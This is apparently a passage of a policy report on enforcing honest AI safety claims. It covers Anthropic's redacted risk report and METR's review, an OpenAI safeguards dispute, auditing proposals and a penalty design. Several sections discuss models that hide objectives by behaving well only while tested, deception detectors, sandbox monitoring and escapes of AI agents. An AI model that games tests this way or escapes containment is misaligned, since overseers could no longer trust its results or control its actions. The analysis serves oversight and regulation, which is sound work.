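Anthropic's public report stated that the company had not reached the threshold, though it was less confident of this than before, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. In the report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low" in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

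The reviewer was METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, sets out how the two versions compared:

| | Public version | Private version |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of research | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Central estimate just below 2, and more likely too high than too low |
| Could it be more than 2? | Threshold not met, with less confidence than before | "It seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

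METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, meaning that a year of work produces as much progress as 1.97 years did before. This is about 11 days of progress at the old pace short of a full doubling, a difference far too small to measure reliably. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

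METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then.

Anthropic's public statement was therefore not clearly false. Anthropic did think the figure was probably below two, and it told readers that its confidence had fallen. But it omitted the important fact that it considered the opposite conclusion plausible. Anthropic also wrote both versions, so it is clear who knew, unlike in the case of PG&E's letter about its "draft" policy.

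The omission did not change the conclusion that catastrophic risk was low. But it might have mattered to a legislator deciding how soon to act on AI that improves itself, who would read "plausibly past the threshold" differently from "not yet".

### What METR could not publish

METR also studied the pace of Anthropic's research in October. Brinsa reports that most of METR's team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the pace had been as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. These findings describe October, so they cannot show that Anthropic was wrong in August.

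Outsiders cannot check much of what AI developers say against the developers' internal evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

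That reason is a strong one for withholding details of how Anthropic trains its models. It is a much weaker reason for omitting the sentence about plausibly exceeding a factor of two, because a rival would have learned nothing from it about how to do the same. The public version already said that AI was making research significantly faster, so it is hard to see what Anthropic protected by leaving that sentence out.

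The redactions do not seem to have softened METR's conclusions. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and had the right to tell readers when Anthropic had removed something important. It had less protection in an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered a different part of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers changed no conclusions, but readers have to trust both parties more when one can block publication.

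In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggested that Congress demand the full report. He pointed out that anyone who looked only at released models could still explain the faster progress as a single jump. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely, and outsiders had not seen those scores.

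### From "not yet" to "met"

In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. Four days later, in an amended filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models.

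This is not an admission that the August report was wrong. The threshold covers progress that the company observes or expects, so Anthropic could cross it without any change in its measurements, by becoming more confident about its next models. For the same reason, a measured rate just under two could never settle whether it had crossed the threshold. Fully judging the August report would also require knowing what Anthropic's researchers expected at the time.

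The November filing reached investors before Anthropic's shares began trading. If the company had kept saying "not yet" while its staff expected a doubling, buyers would have had a much stronger argument that the registration statement misled them.

### A sound conclusion on poor evidence

Anthropic's February report put the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research at "very low". METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. The company had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

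A small survey can give a reassuring result by chance. If 16 randomly chosen employees all say a model could not replace a researcher, as many as 17 percent of the whole staff could still believe the model could, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the original report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests of the model. The FTC requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a claim when they make it, so later evidence would not fix the problem under that rule. Readers of a risk report have the same reason to want the evidence first, although the report is not an advertisement. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

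METR could criticise both reports in this detail because Anthropic gave it non-public material. A developer that shared no such material with an outside reviewer would have avoided this criticism, even if its public report had left out more.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's safety framework, meaning OpenAI thought it capable enough to help cause significant harm. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports a complaint by The Midas Project that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its framework required for such a model. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what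 it can do.

OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework, but also called the wording ambiguous. In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the original text did not look ambiguous to him.

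OpenAI and The Midas Project also disagree about whether GPT-5.3-Codex is capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that the model had not demonstrated this ability in the company's tests, and that its internal experts agreed. But OpenAI has also said that it has no definitive way to measure the ability and uses substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

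If OpenAI did release the model without the safeguards, it kept its promise in only one of four possible situations:

| | The model has long-range autonomy | The model does not |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity risk is enough to require safeguards | Promise broken | Promise broken |
| The framework requires both | Promise broken | Promise kept |

OpenAI needs to be right about both the text and the model, and its evidence on the model is indirect. Suppose that half of all models this capable have long-range autonomy, and that the substitute tests never flag a model that lacks it but miss 30 percent of the models that have it. A model that passes would still have a 23 percent chance of being autonomous. OpenAI has not published how often its tests miss autonomous models, so outsiders cannot calculate how much a pass lowers that chance.

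The timing also weakens OpenAI's position, because it explained its reading of the rule when it released the model and could have clarified any ambiguity before the rule became inconvenient. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, but OpenAI described its explanation as a clarification, not a change. Good faith might not protect OpenAI either, because the law's good-faith exception applies to misleading statements and not to the separate duty to follow the framework.

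None of this establishes that OpenAI lied. The company published its interpretation, which anyone could compare with the framework, as the Midas Project did. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In July 2023 Google and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to publish reports on all significant new models they released to the public, covering the models' limitations and the safety tests the companies had run. This commitment applied to models more powerful than the best ones available at the time.

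Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, in late March 2025 without a safety report. Within days it opened the model to users of its free app. In mid-April it published a short report, which critics said was too sparse for them to check whether Google had kept its promises. It published a fuller technical report in June.

Google said that the first release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. This defence is weak because the release was still public, although the experimental label may have warned users to expect faults. On an ordinary reading, Google broke its commitment when it released the model.

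People who want to know whether a model is safe need the report when they start using it. By that standard, the April report made up for only part of the breach, because people had already used the model for weeks without it. Google could argue that it had only to publish a report eventually, since the commitment did not set a deadline.

Of the four questions, only the first has a clear answer here, which is that Google had promised a report. Without that report, nobody outside Google could say in March what its tests showed. The missing report does not suggest that Google knew of a danger or falsified a result. Its staff may have done all the tests properly and not written them up in time.

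SB 53 now requires a risk summary at release, but it leaves some room for Google's argument because making a model available mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deploying it. A developer could try to claim that exception for an "experimental" release, although this would be difficult if anyone with a free account could use the model to write emails.

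## Which enforcement tools suit AI developers

Every enforcement tool that governments have used on utilities works better when outsiders can check the firm's statements. AI developers are harder to check than utilities, so compulsory records and independent audits would probably do more to keep them honest than higher fines alone. Fines have to rise too, because a developer that discovers it has made a false statement can currently save money by keeping quiet.

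### How far the comparison with utilities holds

A few companies build the most capable AI models, just as three utilities supply most of California's electricity. In both industries, governments rely on the companies' own data. The worst accidents are rare, so governments can learn little about the risk from a few years without one.

Governments also use the products they regulate. California's agencies have access to Anthropic's Claude, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Officials could therefore be reluctant to shut a developer down, although a state can change its AI supplier much more easily than its power grid.

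The differences matter more for enforcement:

| | Utilities | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of safety | Often agreed, such as a pressure test | None agreed |
| Useful life of evidence | Years or decades | Weeks or months |
| Prices | Set by a commission | Set by the market |
| Competition | Little | Strong |
| Reasons for secrecy | Usually weak | Often strong |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "as appropriate" to keep discretion over major decisions. The study covered written commitments, so a company with a low score may still be careful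 in practice, but a regulator can hardly punish a company for breaking such vague commitments.

Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and software. For example, a sandbox that contained one model may not contain a more capable one a few months later.

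California's utilities commission could make PG&E's shareholders pay for safer pipes because it sets PG&E's prices. Nobody has that power over an AI developer. But competition limits how much of a fine a developer can pass on to customers, so its owners probably bear most of it. Competition also makes a false assurance more valuable to a developer racing to launch.

An AI developer that published every weakness in its sandbox would help attackers, whereas a gas company rarely has a good reason to hide a pressure chart. Someone therefore has to read the developer's confidential evidence on the public's behalf.

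### What each tool needs in order to work

**Fines** deter a firm only if they outweigh what it expects to gain, and SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too low for that. Fines also work best on things a regulator can measure, such as pollution, and many safety claims about AI can't be checked by measurement.

**Liability for damage** changed San Diego Gas & Electric's behaviour because investigators could trace a fire to its equipment and the company had to pay whether or not it was at fault. Computer logs might also let investigators trace a cyberattack by escaped AI agents. If a chatbot helped someone build a weapon, the chatbot's contribution would be much harder to separate from that of textbooks or accomplices. The damage could also exceed everything the developer owns. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude AI-related harm altogether.

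**Prosecution** requires a specific false statement and proof of what the speaker knew. Prosecutors had both at Davis-Besse, where an engineer's estimate contradicted a letter to the NRC. AI developers have made many of their safety claims to the public, in general terms. The reports they must now file with state governments should contain more specific statements. But the federal false-statement crime covers matters before the federal government, so it would not normally apply to a lie told to a California office.

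**Disclosure duties** improved American water supplies and workplaces when regulators could check the published facts. Unlike water customers, AI customers can switch suppliers in response to a disclosure, but they have trouble knowing whether it is true. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines laws that require developers to describe their training data. An outsider can rarely verify such a description from the finished model, because a model can learn from a text without ever repeating it. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (ARI, 2025) warns that without outside verification, SB 53 may be enforced only in fairly egregious cases.

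**Whistleblower protection** helps when employees can see both the evidence and the public statement, as they could at TEPCO and Chubu and often can at AI developers. But SB 53 protects only some AI developers' employees and offers no rewards for reporting, and employees who own shares may lose money if they report a problem. Outside researchers also need protection. California's expert working group recommended legal "safe harbors" for people who test AI systems, like those for cybersecurity testers, according to Inside Global Tech (2025).

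**Withholding approval** hurt Chubu badly because it could not restart Hamaoka without that approval. No American state requires developers to get approval before they train or release a model. If one did, officials would have no agreed standard to apply, and they might approve weak plans, as California did when it issued wildfire safety certificates.

A power to stop one dangerous activity would be easier to use. In August 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general called on OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that led to the Hugging Face breach until it could show that the testing was safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), but OpenAI was free to refuse. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act* (2026), a California bill introduced on 7 December, would let the state's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency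 orders to contain an incident. Such an order could cost a developer far more than a fine and, like the shutdown that TEPCO may have feared, could tempt the developer to hide the incident.

**Outside auditors** in Gujarat reported much more honestly when factories stopped choosing and paying them. Most plans for auditing AI developers would still let the developer choose or pay its auditor.

### Who audits, and who pays

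Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors verify developers' safety claims using confidential evidence. Auditors would interview staff and examine model internals, training processes, and records of governance and of how the company divides its computing power. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

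The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, such as METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage. The second, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, which even a good audit cannot do today. Some of the proposal's authors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit from a larger market for audits.

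Illinois is the first state to require audits of AI models, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The developer must hire the auditor, according to Latham & Watkins, another law firm. This gives developers the same power over auditors that factories had in Gujarat, and that power is greater because there are so few developers. If an audit firm gets all its income from two large developers that pay similar fees, it risks losing half by offending one of them. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a warning about auditors that depend on a few big clients, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

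The ASSURE Act would come closer to the Gujarat system. The state would assign evaluators to work inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. A levy on all large developers could pay for them, so no evaluator's income would depend on pleasing one company.

Finding enough auditors will be difficult. Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. TechNet, an industry group, complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", CNHI reported. Other states are developing the profession first. California will convene working groups to write standards for auditors, and Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing system, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party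 audits*.

Experts also move between developers, research groups and government. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the California office that receives incident reports. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. This is sensible but would shrink an already small pool of experts.

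Their proposal would give the public a summary or redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators. In Illinois the report also goes to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, according to Carahsoft. A developer with the final say over redactions can remove embarrassing findings along with dangerous ones. METR could at least tell readers when Anthropic had removed something important. A stronger rule would make the developer give a reason for each cut, let the auditor decide whether to allow it, and have the regulator settle disputes using the full report.

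### What a passed test can prove

Better access does not help if the test cannot answer the question. Most safety testing is behavioural, meaning that testers give a model tasks and observe what it does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that such tests cannot support some of the most important claims:

1. Laws increasingly ask for evidence that a model lacks some dangerous property, such as a hidden objective.
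2. A model with a hidden objective might recognise a test and behave well until it is over.
3. Its test results would then look the same as those of a model with no hidden objective.
4. Passing the test therefore cannot show that the objective is absent.

An AI model may appear safe only while it is being tested, a problem that does not arise when engineers test pipes. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the argument has limits. Behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability, such as writing a working cyberattack, because the model demonstrates it during the test. They are also often good enough for narrower claims, such as how a model treats different groups of people.

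Researchers can instead look inside the model, though Seth and Sankarapu do not think the methods for doing so are mature enough to settle the question alone. They cite a study in which simple detectors, trained on a model's internal activity, caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. But if only 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a detector that caught 95 of them would also flag 999 honest ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Independent auditors also rarely get the access they would need to run such detectors.

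A developer can also make safety depend less on the model's objectives. If a sandbox would contain even a model with harmful objectives, nobody needs to prove that the model has none. The developer still has to show that the sandbox is secure, which is also hard, but engineers can attack a sandbox and inspect its connections. Laws should therefore treat "we found no sign of a hidden objective" as a report of a test, and should not accept "the model has no hidden objective" on behavioural evidence alone.

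### A design for one claim

Suppose a developer wants to write on its website on 1 March: "Our test environment is isolated and monitored." The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August complained that it had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated environment was isolated, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026). Under this design, a developer could not publish the sentence until it had a dated file containing:

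- a definition of both words, for example that the test machines can reach only two listed servers and that a person reviews every alert within an hour
- the results of an attempt to break out, run by people who did not build the environment and using the developer's most capable model
- the number of test runs in the previous month, and how many of them the monitoring covered
- every known escape and unexplained alert
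- the signature of a manager who has compared the sentence with the file

The file would expire after 90 days, or sooner if the developer changed the network or began testing a more capable model. The developer would then have to renew the file or take the sentence down.

A state-assigned auditor could read the whole file and compare the list of test runs with the monitoring logs. If 1 percent of 10,000 runs had gone unmonitored, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. The auditor could also run an unannounced test in which a harmless program tries to reach an outside server, and see whether anyone notices. The regulator would get the full report, and the public would get the definitions, the dates, the number of runs and the auditor's conclusion.

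On 10 April an engineer discovers that an agent reached an outside server three days earlier. The developer must tell the server's owner, and it must tell the regulator within 24 hours, the deadline the ASSURE Act would set for incidents. Within three days it must also post a correction above the original sentence, saying that the claim was wrong and when it became wrong. A filing like PG&E's "Errata" would not meet this requirement. The developer also pauses its tests for repairs, which costs it $15 million.

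The penalty would depend on the quality of the file and on whether the developer owned up. Assume that a developer with no proper file saved $10 million by skipping the checks:

| | Corrected within three days | Concealed, then discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Proper file on 1 March | No penalty | $200 million |
| No proper file | $12 million | $210 million |

A developer without a proper file would lose $27 million by reporting the escape, including the cost of the pause. If it concealed the escape, it would pay the $210 million and pause its tests only if someone found out. With a 25 percent chance of discovery after two years and the same 8 percent discount rate, concealment would cost it about $48 million on average. Reporting would be cheaper if the chance of discovery was above about 14 percent. If the chance was 10 percent, the $200 million fine for concealment would have to rise to about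 $290 million to make concealment cost as much as reporting.

The penalty for a late correction could grow each day, but in this example it should stop growing at about $30 million, because beyond roughly that point a developer that had already hesitated would do better to stay silent. If a falsehood was concealed, the manager who signed the file should also have to repay bonuses, even after leaving the company.

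SB 53's penalty is far too small to have this effect. Suppose the developer faced a $1 million fine for concealment and nothing for owning up. Even if it were certain to be caught after two years, the fine and the delayed pause would cost about $13.7 million in present value, less than the $15 million cost of pausing now. A $200 million fine would be only slightly more than one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. California would need a new law to impose it and to give auditors the power to inspect the file.

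### Would developers publish less?

A serious objection to larger penalties is that developers could respond by saying as little as possible. Bauer-Kahan, who wants stricter rules, acknowledges that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control comes from companies' voluntary reports. California's complaint also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against the company, as Boone reports, and other developers have presumably noticed.

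Developers were already vague when they faced little risk of a penalty, so lower penalties would not make them specific. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored poorly came out before SB 53 took effect, and some had become weaker over time without a clear explanation. The law could instead require every large developer to state how it isolates and monitors its tests, so that leaving this out would also be a violation.

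Developers should still be able to publish bad news that the law does not require them to disclose. A legislature could prevent regulators from increasing a penalty because of a prompt, voluntary disclosure, while leaving the developer responsible for any earlier lie the disclosure exposed. Some companies would probably still publish less research about their models' failures, and the confidential reports to auditors would only partly make up for that loss.

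### Can a regulator tell an honest error from a lie?

The science of AI safety is uncertain, so careful developers will sometimes be wrong. The design therefore compares a developer's statement with the file, not with what happened later. A developer that writes "we ran these tests and found no hidden objective, but a model that hid one well could have passed" has told the truth even if the model turns out to have a hidden objective. If the developer leaves out the caveat although its own researchers insisted on it, the file will show that.

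Some honest disagreements would remain, such as the one between Anthropic and METR over how much AI had sped up research. In those cases, a regulator should require the company to publish the doubts about its claim. It should reserve fines for companies that had no reasonable basis for a claim or hid evidence against it.

Hindsight is a harder problem. After an escape, every ignored alert looks like an obvious warning, even if staff had correctly dismissed many similar ones. An auditor's report from before the escape would help a court because it would record how the evidence looked to an outsider who did not know an escape would follow.
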